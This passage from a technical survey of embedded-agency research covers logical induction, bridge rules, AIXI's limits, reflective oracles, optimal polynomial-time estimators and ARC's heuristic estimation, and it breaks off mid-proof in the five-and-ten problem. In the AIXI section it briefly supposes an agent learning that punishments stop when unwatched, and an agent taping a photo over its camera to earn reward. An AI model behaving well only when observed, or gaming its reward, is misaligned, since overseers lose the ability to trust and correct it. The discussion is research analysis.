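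The algorithm does better than the criterion requires, though not by a useful amount. The combined trader never gains more than \$1 or loses more than \$2, and it holds a fraction $2^{-k-b}$ of the $k$th trader with budget $b$, so the $k$th trader with that budget can never gain more than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the 90th trader with a budget of \$10, the limit is about $4 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. If that trader were the one selling overpriced 7s for a gain of 5 cents each, it could make nearly $10^{32}$ sales before the price had to fall.

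The criterion also does not determine a single correct set of probabilities. Different logical inductors can disagree forever about sentences that the axioms leave undecided, and they can disagree about the rest for any finite length of time. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) developed a different model of fair bets on unproved statements and also considered markets whose traders have limited computing power. MacFie concluded that some subjectivity would remain in what the mathematician Doron Zeilberger calls semi-rigorous proofs, which show that a theorem is true with high probability rather than with certainty.

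Logical inductors have two further limitations for agents. An agent that needs to know one fact before it acts cannot direct the algorithm to work on that fact, and the algorithm does not weigh the value of more computation against the resources it would use. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that an agent could consult a partly trained logical inductor while deciding how to allocate its computing time, but they describe this as speculation.

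The other gap concerns false statements. An agent choosing between actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one, but if the agent is a deterministic program, all but one of these suppositions contradict facts about its own code. Until such a supposition is refuted, a logical inductor must still allow for it, and the probabilities conditional on it may well be sensible, much as mathematicians before 1994 could discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. But the supposition's probability goes to zero, and none of the theorems guarantees that probabilities conditional on it are reasonable. Researchers have since used logical induction to build decision theories and, in 2026, models of agents that predict their own actions, and they have therefore needed another way to evaluate the actions an agent does not take.

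## Hypotheses that must contain the agent, 2013 to 2016

Logical induction assigns probabilities to sentences, but it doesn't specify what form an embedded agent's hypotheses about the physical world should take. Rob Bensinger, working from notes by Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised that question in a series of essays that began with *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013). In Solomonoff's method, a hypothesis is a program that prints the reasoner's observations. A theory in physics instead describes particles or fields, including those that make up the physicist. Naturalized induction requires hypotheses like these, which describe the learner as part of the world.

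### Bridge rules

A robot with a camera and an arm might have a physical hypothesis that gives the position of every particle in the room, including the robot's own. To test the hypothesis, the robot has to work out what its camera would record, so it needs a bridge rule such as "pixel 12 reads 1 when the voltage in this circuit is above half a volt". To plan, it also needs a bridge rule for the arm, such as "when I choose 'lift', current flows into this motor".

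A designer could fix these bridge rules in advance, but the designer might get them wrong, and the rules can change. For example, someone might swap two camera cables, or slow the arm by putting a magnet next to a fuse. Bensinger therefore proposed that an agent treat its bridge rules as uncertain hypotheses and revise them along with its hypotheses about physics.

Simplifying one of the two kinds of hypothesis can complicate the other. Bensinger's example is Cai, an imaginary agent that sees four patches of color and supposes that it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid. Each patch shows the state of a neighboring tile, which is black, white or gray. In one hypothesis, black tiles always look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta, but the laws by which tiles change have several exceptions. In another, the only law is that adjacent gray and white tiles exchange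 shades, but a gray tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colors next.

A simplicity prior might give each combination the weight

$$2^{-(\ell_{\text{physics}} + \ell_{\text{bridge}})}$$

where each $\ell$ is a length in bits. A 60-bit physics with a 20-bit bridge would then start level with a 40-bit physics and a 40-bit bridge. If long bridge rules cost nothing, an agent could conclude that the universe is a single apricot and let the bridge derive every experience from its atoms. If they cost too much, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations. Adding the two lengths is a natural compromise, but *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that we might not give the two kinds of hypothesis the right penalties relative to each other.

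### What AIXI cannot represent

AIXI has one fixed bridge rule: the agent observes whatever the environment program prints, and the program receives whatever the agent chooses. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) pictures this as two computers that take turns copying bits onto each other's input tapes and can't otherwise affect each other. But a volcano harms a robot by melting it, not by sending it unhelpful bits. In AIXI's formula, the agent at every later step still has its whole history and picks the best action, so no hypothesis describes a world that corrupts its memory or stops it from computing.

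It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A reader called V_V replied to Bensinger that such an agent can still consider its own destruction, as a state of the world in which it can never again earn reward. This seems right, though it may not settle the question. AIXI's sum includes programs that return zero reward forever after an anvil falls on the robot, and if these have enough weight, AIXI will avoid the anvil. V_V thought the real difficulty was the familiar problem of traps.

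But AIXI can never have observed its own destruction, so it needs some other reason to give those programs weight. Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) points out that a naturalized agent could see another robot get crushed, recognize the similar design and expect the same to happen to itself. AIXI has no hypothesis in which it is a machine of the same kind. AIXI's defender in the dialogue suggests mildly punishing the robot whenever it approaches a cliff, and expects AIXI to generalize from this, since it excels at prediction. The reply is that AIXI would learn which dangers its trainers recognize, and might also learn that the punishments stop when nobody is watching. These arguments are informal and don't prove how AIXI would behave.

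There is a clearer case for the claim that AIXI cannot represent its own computing. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a game called Heating Up. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but the agent can find X only through a very long computation (reversing a hash), which generates heat. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward is

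$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent overheats} \\ 1 & \text{if it stays cool and chooses P} \\ 10 & \text{if it stays cool and chooses X} \end{cases}$$

An environment in AIXI's sense is a function from actions to observations and rewards. It must give the same reward to any two agents that output X, even if one of them overheated while computing it, so no such environment can represent this game. Kosoy and Appel later found further faults in Cartesian agents.

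Soares also tried to state what a solution would have to achieve. Solomonoff's original problem is fully specified. The possible environments are all programs $M$ that print bits, and a predictor $A$ has the score

$$\sum_{M} 2^{-\ell(M)} \sum_{t} \log P_A(M_t \mid M_1 \ldots M_{t-1})$$

The inner sum rewards $A$ for giving high probability to the bits that $M$ prints, and the outer sum gives more weight to simple programs.

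Every part of this formula is hard to adapt to an embedded agent. Almost no program contains the agent, so the sum should presumably cover only those that do, but nobody had a good definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set of environments also has to include the real world, whose physics may be unlike anything we expect, and it isn't obvious how to measure simplicity over such a set. The score is hard to adapt because an embedded agent could improve its predictions by building new sensors or making its surroundings more predictable, and Soares did not know whether either should count as success.

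Goals raise a similar problem. If an agent's reward depends on its camera showing smiling faces, the agent can earn the reward by taping a photograph in front of the lens. To make an agent pursue something outside its sensors, such as diamonds, we would have to identify carbon atoms within whatever model of physics the agent ends up with.

### A learner larger than its hypotheses

One might hope to fit an agent into its own hypotheses by limiting its computing time. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only programs with a length of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. There are about $2^l$ of these, so the agent itself needs about

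$$t \cdot 2^l$$

steps per turn. With $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000$, this is about a billion. A world that contains the agent must do at least as much computing per turn as the agent does, which is far above the limit of 1,000 steps. As Soares points out, the agent therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising $t$ to a billion would admit worlds of that size, but the agent would then need about $10^{15}$ steps. Whatever the limit, a learner that runs every hypothesis below it costs more than any of them.

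The obstacle here is time rather than the length of the description. AIXI*tl* can't run its own source code to the end within a turn and also run everything else on its list. Bensinger argued in 2013, much as Demski and Garrabrant did later, that no agent can represent itself completely, but a program can obtain its own complete source code by a standard technique called quining, and the source code of AIXI*tl* is fairly short.

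Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior replaces the fixed limit with a gradual penalty for slow programs. In one version, a program $p$ that takes $t_n$ steps to print the first $n$ bits of data has the weight

$$\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t_n}$$

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. If $p$ is the true environment, the predictor's total logarithmic loss over those $n$ bits is at most $\ell(p) + \log_2 t_n$ bits. Suppose $n$ is 1,000. For a world that takes $n^2$ steps, the running time adds only about 20 bits to this bound, so the predictor learns quickly. For a world that takes $2^n$ steps it adds 1,000 bits, and one could do as well by guessing every bit with a fair coin. The obvious way to compute the speed prior's predictions takes time at least exponential in $n$, and any world that contains the predictor is at least as slow. So the predictor no longer rules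 out its own world, but it has no useful guarantee of learning it.

Time limits turn an uncomputable sum into something a large enough computer could run, but they do not help with Heating Up, because the environment still receives only the agent's outputs. Letting those outputs rewrite the agent's code is not enough either. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* points out that the result is no longer AIXI*tl*. One reader replied that it would still be AIXI*tl* on the first step, but expected it to perform very poorly, because it would start without a good model of self-modification and would probably replace itself with something useless.

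Soares concluded that an embedded agent has to reason about worlds that it cannot compute, so naturalized induction depends partly on logical uncertainty. No satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed in early 2015. Logical induction provided part of one in 2016, but its theorems don't specify which worlds the agent should consider or how to connect those worlds to its senses.

### What computable learners miss

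Even without a time limit, a program that predicts the next bit after any finite string of bits will get every bit of some computable sequence wrong. A second program can generate that sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits printed so far and printing the opposite of its prediction. Hilary Putnam began the study of computable predictors in 1963, and *Mechanical Turkeys* (Belot, 2025) sets out how much they fail to predict.

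A learner with unlimited computing power can solve the task by listing all computable sequences, finding the earliest one that fits the data so far and using it to predict the next bit. Each false candidate ahead of the true one eventually fails, so after finitely many mistakes every prediction is correct. Belot calls this learning by enumeration. A Bayesian who gives every computable sequence some prior probability does equally well. No program can carry out either method in full, because no program can list all the computable sequences and nothing else.

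A computable learner by enumeration has to use a smaller list that one program can generate, and it learns only the sequences on that list. This excludes some families of sequences that other programs can learn easily. For example, if all programs are numbered, a sequence is self-describing when it begins with $k$ zeros followed by a 1 and program number $k$ prints it. A program can learn every self-describing sequence with a single mistake by predicting 0 until the first 1 appears, counting the zeros before it, and then running the program with that number.

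No program that always produces a prediction can learn all of these sequences. For any such predictor, there is a program that obtains its own number $e$, prints $e$ zeros and a 1, and then prints the opposite of each bit the predictor predicts. The sequence is self-describing, and the predictor is wrong about every bit after the first 1. The simple method escapes this argument only because it sometimes gives no answer. If the data are not self-describing, program number $k$ may run forever, which is a serious drawback for an agent that has to act at every step.

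Belot proved that computable Bayesians face a version of the same choice. For any computable predictor, including one that sometimes never answers, there is a computable prior that favors the predictor's answer whenever it gives one. But the construction relies on the prior favoring that answer only very slightly. If the predictor takes five steps to answer 0, the prior gives 0 a probability of about 50.0001%, and if the predictor never answers, the probability stays at exactly 50%. A computable prior whose probability for the right bit approaches 1 can learn only families that some always-answering predictor can learn. And a computable prior that comes to favor the right bit on every self-describing sequence can't give probability 1 to the data being computable. A computable Bayesian who knows that the world is computable must therefore either leave this knowledge out of the prior or fail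 to learn some sequences that other programs can learn.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) found a way to include an agent in its own hypotheses by giving up ordinary computability. Their paper, *Reflective Oracles*, starts from the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. If both are deterministic programs and each can predict the other perfectly, there is no consistent outcome, because whoever is about to lose would switch. If each tries to predict by running the other's code, neither ever finishes.

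A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The programs can also flip coins. A question consists of a program $M$ and a number $p$, and it asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Writing $M^O$ for the program running with access to the oracle $O$, the requirement for programs that always halt with output 0 or 1 is

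$$P(M^O = 1) > p \ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p) = 1$$

$$P(M^O = 1) < p \ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p) = 0$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Now take a program that asks the oracle whether it will probably output 1, and then does the opposite:

$$M^O = 1 - O(M, 0.5)$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above one half, the oracle would always answer 1, so $q$ would be 1 and $M$ would never output 1. If $1-q$ were below one half, the oracle would always answer 0, and $M$ would always output 1. The only consistent value is $q = 1/2$. Because the oracle's answer is random, the program can't reliably make it wrong. With a threshold of 0.8, $M$ outputs 1 exactly 80% of the time by the same reasoning, much as a logical inductor's price for the sentence about its own price settles at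 80 cents.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can satisfy these conditions for all programs at once. They start with any table of numbers between 0 and 1. It has an entry for each question, giving the chance that the oracle answers 1, and an entry for each program, giving the chance that the program outputs 1. They then revise the table as follows.

- For a question $(M,p)$, the new entry is 1 if the table's value for $M$ is above $p$ and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
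- For a program, look one step ahead. If its next step is a coin flip, the new entry is the average of the values for the two possible continuations, weighted by the odds of the coin. If the next step is a question to the oracle, the weights come from the table's entry for that question. If the program halts, the entry is its output.

A table that this revision can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such a table exists. The existence proof for logical inductors used Brouwer's theorem, which requires a continuous map, but here the entry for a question jumps from 0 to 1 as the value for $M$ passes $p$. Kakutani's theorem still applies because the entry can be anything from 0 to 1 when the value for $M$ equals $p$. The proof also extends to programs that may never halt, but it gives no method for finding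 the table.

An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, of what would happen if it took action 0 or action 1. It writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If action 0 pays \$20 and action 1 pays \$15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375. The oracle answers 0, and the agent takes action 0. The world that $E$ simulates may contain other agents that reason in the same way, including some that are reasoning about this one. Each of them only asks the oracle a single question, so there is no infinite loop. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, both play heads half the time.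 The construction takes as given a model of what would happen under each action, so it does not explain how an agent should evaluate actions that it will not take.

### Agents that model one another

A Bayesian can learn to predict another agent if its prior has a grain of truth about that agent's policy. If both agents are Bayesians, each agent's prior has to include the policy that is the best response to the other agent's prior. Before 2016, researchers knew how to arrange this only for small sets of policies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains every policy of the form "cooperate until step $t$ or until the other player defects, then always defect". The best response to any beliefs about these policies is also in the set. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, destroys this property.

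Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, solved the problem for a very large class of environments, including every one that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can compute. A program with the same oracle can also compute a Solomonoff-style mixture of all these environments and the best policy for that mixture. The agent therefore needs no more computational power than its hypotheses, which include worlds containing other agents just like it.

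They also showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. At level $k$ of a search, a program considers possible answers to the first $k$ questions, with probabilities in multiples of $2^{-k}$, and checks them for consistency by running the relevant programs for $k$ steps. It extends a consistent candidate to the next level and backs up if no extension works. It returns to any given level only finitely often, so the answers eventually settle. No program can use a reflective oracle to decide in general whether other programs halt, because the random answers remove the necessary information.

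If all the agents know what game they are playing, and each acts optimally given the others' policies, they play a Nash equilibrium. Bayesian agents that also have to learn the game can fail to reach one, even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two thirds of the time, while the other always plays heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but each has a prior under which departing from its routine very likely leads to zero reward forever, so neither ever tries.

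Thompson sampling avoids this. An agent that uses it picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all agents do this, the probability that each of them is within any given margin of its best response approaches 1. The agents may still fail to cooperate, because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes, permanent defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is also an equilibrium.

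Kosoy objects that the solution requires every agent to use the same reflective oracle, although many different ones exist. Suppose two drivers approach each other and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for any equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it, so one oracle has both drivers keep left and another has both keep right. If each driver consults a different oracle, they crash, because each oracle is right about the driver who consults it but wrong about the other driver. In effect, someone has to coordinate the agents' designs in advance. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the 2016 results and concedes that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. This difficulty matters for the later agents that researchers have built on reflective oracles.

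The oracle also answers every question instantly and without using any resources, so it can't help the agent in Heating Up, whose problem is that thinking makes it hot. Fallenstein and colleagues thought this idealization could still be useful, because a model of perfect reasoners inside their world might separate problems caused by limited computation from those caused by being part of the world. Reflective oracles show that an agent with enough computational power can include itself among its hypotheses without contradiction.

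## The best estimate within a time limit, 2016 to 2026

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) includes a time limit in the definition of a good belief. Under this definition, the right probability is, roughly, the output of the most accurate program that can finish in time. Reflective oracles and logical inductors don't establish what an agent with a fixed amount of time should believe when the time is up, because the oracles answer instantly and an inductor becomes reliable at some unknown later date.

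Kosoy's opening example is a car with the license plate 7614829. A friend offers ten to one that the number is composite. About one in sixteen numbers of this size is prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then 5/4. That makes the probability that it is prime a little over 20%, and betting on prime at these odds is worthwhile above about 9%. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but it was still a good bet for someone who could do only that much arithmetic.

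### Competing against every efficient program

Logical induction assigns probabilities to every sentence of a formal language. Kosoy doubted that this always makes sense, because a bet on whether an odd perfect number exists might never be settled, whereas a bet on a license plate can be settled with a predictable amount of work. Kosoy's 2016 theory therefore covers only questions with definite answers. It also needs a probability distribution over the questions, since a program's average accuracy depends on which questions it is likely to be given.

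For each size $k$, let $D^k$ be a distribution over questions $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the correct answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. (The theory also allows other bounded numbers as answers.) An estimator $P$ is a program whose running time is at most some polynomial in $k$. It is optimal if, for every other such program $Q$,

$$E_{x\sim D^k}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \;\le\; E_{x\sim D^k}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k)$$

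where $\varepsilon$ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/k$, $1/k^2$ and every other inverse power of $k$. Without this allowance, $Q$ could win at small sizes by storing a few answers in its code. The allowance has a cost, which is that the definition guarantees nothing at any particular size, much as the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing on any particular day.

Squared error is a suitable score because it is lowest for an accurate probability. Suppose the answer is yes for a fraction $q$ of some questions that a program can't tell apart. If the program answers $p$ to all of them, its average squared error is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$.

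The license plate example doesn't quite fit this definition, because primality can be tested in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would have to be almost perfect. As Kosoy notes, justifying an answer of 20% would require a stricter time limit.

### Why the errors have no pattern

An optimal estimator makes errors, but no efficient program can find a pattern in them. To see why, let $S$ be any efficient program with outputs between −1 and 1, and let

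$$c = E\big[(P-f)\,S\big]$$

measure how strongly its outputs go together with $P$'s errors. If $c$ were far from zero, one could improve $P$ by subtracting a small multiple of $S$. The error of the corrected program $Q = P - tS$ is

$$E\big[(Q-f)^2\big] = E\big[(P-f)^2\big] - 2tc + t^2E\big[S^2\big]$$

With $c = 0.1$, for example, a correction of $t = 0.1$ would reduce the error by at least 0.01. Since $P$ is optimal, no correction can gain more than $\varepsilon$, so $2tc - t^2 \le \varepsilon$. Setting $t$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, with the same sign as $c$, gives

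$$|c| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

(The best correction varies with $k$, and Kosoy's general proof lets $Q$ receive a very short hint about its size.)

Kosoy calls this property orthogonality, because the line from a point to the nearest point of a plane meets the plane at a right angle. The converse also holds. For any efficient $Q$,

$$E\big[(Q-f)^2\big] = E\big[(P-f)^2\big] + E\big[(Q-P)^2\big] + 2E\big[(Q-P)(P-f)\big]$$

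The middle term can't be negative, and the last term is negligible if $P$'s errors have no pattern, since $Q-P$ is an efficient program. In that case, $Q$ can't beat $P$ by more than a negligible amount.

Calibration is a special case. Let $S$ output 1 when $P(x)$ is between 70% and 80%, and 0 otherwise. If $P$'s errors are uncorrelated with $S$, they average out over the questions where $S$ outputs 1, so the frequency of yes answers among those questions must be close to the 70–80% range. Kosoy proved that if those questions make up a fraction $\alpha$ of all questions, the frequency is within $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$ of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this is 1.4 percentage points if they make up half of all questions, and 10 points if they make up 1%.

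Orthogonality requires more than calibration because $S$ can also depend on the question. If there were a quick test for odd digits of π, an estimator that still gave every distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7 would be well calibrated overall. But its errors would be correlated with the test's result, so it would not be optimal. An optimal estimator must be calibrated within every reasonably large group that an efficient program can pick out. This also prevents it from improving the record of its 80% claims by mixing in claims it could recognize as certain.

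Several other laws of probability carry over, under suitable technical conditions. If two answers exclude each other, their estimates add. Dividing the estimate for "both $A$ and $B$" by the estimate for $B$ gives a good estimate of $A$ conditional on $B$, provided $B$ isn't too rare. Any two estimators whose errors have no pattern differ only slightly on average.

Kosoy also proved a result about false suppositions, for which logical induction offers no guarantee. If an optimal estimator never comes close to ruling out a condition, any two good estimators of what follows from that condition will nearly agree, even on questions where the condition is false. This is because no efficient program can reliably tell those questions from the others. The result stops being useful once an agent can predict that the condition is false, which is a problem if the condition concerns the agent's own next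 action.

### A bit that deserves a probability of one half

We can say exactly what the best estimate is in an example from cryptography. A one-way permutation $g$ rearranges the $k$-bit strings so that $g(x)$ is easy to compute from $x$, but no efficient program can recover $x$ from $g(x)$ with more than a negligible chance of success.

Let $x$ and $y$ be random strings of $k$ bits each. The question consists of $g(x)$ and $y$. The answer $b$ is 1 if the number of positions where $x$ and $y$ both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For example, if $x$ is 1011 and $y$ is 0110, they share a 1 only in the third position, so $b = 1$. Only one $x$ produces the given $g(x)$, and anyone could find it by trying all $2^k$ strings, so the question determines $b$ and all the uncertainty about it is logical.

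A program that always outputs ½ has a squared error of exactly 0.25. Suppose an efficient program $Q$ had a lower error, $0.25 - \delta$. We could use its output as the probability of guessing 1. The chance of a wrong guess would be

$$E\,|Q-b| \;\le\; \sqrt{E\big[(Q-b)^2\big]} \;=\; \sqrt{\tfrac14-\delta} \;\le\; \tfrac12-\delta$$

An error of 0.24 would thus give correct guesses at least 51% of the time. A guesser that is always right would reveal $x$ in $k$ questions, since the answer is the first bit of $x$ when $y$ is 1000…0, the second bit when $y$ is 0100…0, and so on. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that a guesser that is right only slightly more than half the time is also enough to invert $g$. Since $g$ is one-way, $\delta$ must be negligible, and the constant ½ is an optimal estimator.

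This conclusion assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If someone found an efficient way to invert $g$, the best estimate would become 0 or 1. The same difficulty affects most attempts to show that an estimator is optimal, because that requires proving that no efficient program does better.

### Advice and solved examples

One of Kosoy's theorems proves that an optimal estimator exists for every problem of this kind if programs may receive advice, a string that can depend on the size of the question and the time available but not on the question itself. Advice of logarithmic length is enough. The construction simply uses the best short program for that time limit as the advice, but finding this program may take an enormous amount of computing or be impossible.

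The theorem also uses a weaker standard of optimality. If $\varepsilon(j,k)$ is the excess error at size $j$ with time limit $k$, the requirement is that

$$\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{\varepsilon(j,k)}{k\log k} \;\le\; M\log\log p(j)$$

for some constant $M$ and polynomial $p$. The sum of $1/(k\log k)$ is infinite, so the excess can't stay above any fixed level, but it may be large at some time limits. One consequence is that this standard treats some problems as easy although they take somewhat longer than polynomial time.

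A second theorem removes the need for uncomputable advice when an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers. This is possible for the bit $b$ because anyone can pick $x$ and $y$ first and then compute both $g(x)$ and $b$, even though nobody can efficiently answer a given question. Kosoy's estimator generates solved questions, runs every short program on them, and uses the most accurate program to answer the real question.

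The method is efficient only in the theoretical sense. With a limit of a million steps per run, it would test about a million programs on 130,321 solved questions, which could take more than $10^{17}$ steps. Each program would be at most 19 bits long, and hardly any useful program is that short.

Without advice or solved examples, there may be no optimal estimator. Suppose the only question of each size $k$ is whether the $10^k$th digit of π is a 7. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as both the program that always outputs yes and the program that always outputs no. One of these has zero error at each size, so the estimator must be almost perfect at every large size. If no efficient program can compute these digits, no optimal estimator exists without advice.

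The sensible answer of 10% fails this test, but it can pass if each size has many questions. For example, the question at size $k$ could be about a random position among the first $10^k$ digits. If efficient programs can't predict these digits, always answering 10% is optimal, with an error of 0.09. Logical induction can handle a single question each day because its criterion applies to prices over the whole sequence of days.

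### Deducing an estimate from structure

Kosoy's general method learns from solved examples. The 20% for the license plate came from deduction instead, using the density of primes and the number's last digit. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to make such reasoning precise. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe. Their main tool is to treat two quantities as independent unless there is some reason to think they are related:

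$$E[XY] \approx E[X]\,E[Y]$$

For example, a number near $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of twin primes below $N$, and infinitely many in total. Accounting for known relationships between the two statements raises the estimate by about 30%. The largest correction is for the fact that if $x$ is odd, so is $x+2$.

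The same argument predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs $x$ and $x+1$ are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probabilities account only for chance, so a prediction can be wrong when the reasoner has overlooked a relationship between the numbers.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and outputs a best guess. They listed six requirements, including that the estimator's outputs add up correctly and be consistent with proofs, that irrelevant arguments not change them, and that the estimator presume independence by default. They knew of no program that met all six. They didn't require calibration, and they expected valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic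 Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This is close to Kosoy's orthogonality condition, which also rules out patterns in the errors that any other efficient program could find.

### Competing with random sampling

These requirements gave ARC no clear way to tell whether a method was good enough. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposed a more concrete test, which was to compare the method with sampling. Sampling is the usual way to estimate a program's average output: run the program on random inputs and average the results. ARC conjectured that, given a suitable explanation of the program as advice, an estimate deduced from the program's structure can always be at least as accurate as sampling for about the same amount of computing.

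Suppose a program has $2^n$ possible inputs, and it outputs 1 on each of the 100 that have been checked. A sampler would estimate its average output as 1. A deductive estimator that starts from an estimate of 0, and knows nothing else about the program, would answer $100/2^n$, because it doesn't assume that the program does the same on the remaining inputs. If the program always outputs 1, this estimate is far too low. ARC expects that a short explanation of the program's behavior would then exist, but someone still has to supply it.

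Deduction can do far better than sampling when the structure of a problem is known. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples, while observing the disaster itself would take around $10^{18}$.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, beat sampling for simple neural networks with random weights. Their algorithm never runs the network on an input. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out approximate means, covariances and higher-order statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. For a fixed number of layers of width $n$, they proved that it reaches a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to

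$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{rather than}\quad \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for sampling. The proof assumes that the networks use polynomial activation functions and that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most about $1/n^2$.

They also tested standard networks of width 256 that the proof doesn't cover. For the same amount of computing, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. It estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, which would usually contain no such event.

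This is the kind of problem Kosoy studied, with a random set of weights as the question and the network's average output as the answer. But Wu and colleagues proved only that their method beats sampling, so another efficient program might do better.

Wu and colleagues don't know how to match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the required error becomes very small. Trained networks are even harder, because training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't take into account. They used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC has since started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

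*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 status report by one researcher at ARC, acknowledges that the group doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial case in which structure has to be found and explained. Its clear successes so far concern random objects, which have little structure to explain. ARC also has no formal definition of the deductive, or "mechanistic", estimates it wants. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore hopes to record a network's structure as it forms during training.

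### Deciding what to compute

Kosoy suggested that a bounded agent could use an optimal estimator when it can't calculate an expected utility exactly. The estimator would help the agent judge its options once someone had fixed the question and the time limit. In Kosoy's theory the questions come from a given distribution, and in ARC's work the researcher chooses the quantity to estimate and the accuracy required. Neither approach includes an agent that decides which programs to run.

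Squared error is also a poor guide to that decision. It weights each question by how often it comes up, while an agent may care most about a rare question on which its survival depends. It also ignores the side effects of computing. In Soares's game Heating Up, an estimator could give an accurate probability that a certain action opens the box, but its accuracy score would not include the heat from computing it. To account for such effects, the agent has to treat running a program as an action with its own consequences, as Kosoy proposed in 2019 with Turing reinforcement learning.

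## When the agent's own choice is the uncomputed fact, 2018 to 2023

An agent that decides which programs to run, or decides anything else, has to compare what would follow from each of its options, even though its own code rules out all but one of them. Standard tools break down here. In logic, a false statement implies everything, so "if I take the other option, I get nothing" is true whatever the other option is worth. In probability theory, the expected payoff $U$ of an action $a$ is

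$$E[U \mid A=a] = \frac{E[U\cdot 1_{A=a}]}{P(A=a)}$$

where $1_{A=a}$ is 1 if the agent's action $A$ is $a$, and 0 otherwise. For an action that the agent is certain it won't take, this is zero divided by zero.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty with an agent choosing between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. The agent cares only about money and knows its own source code and that of its world.

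- The world $U$ outputs whatever the agent outputs.
- The agent $A$ spends a very long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if $A=5$ then $U=x$, and if $A=10$ then $U=y$", where $x$ is greater than $y$. If it finds one, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

One would expect the search to fail, but it succeeds. Let $P$ be the statement "if $A=5$ then $U=5$, and if $A=10$ then $U=0$".

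1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof that the agent has time to find.
2. The agent then outputs 5.
3. The world outputs 5 too, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't output 10, so the second half is also true, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
5. Therefore, if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true.

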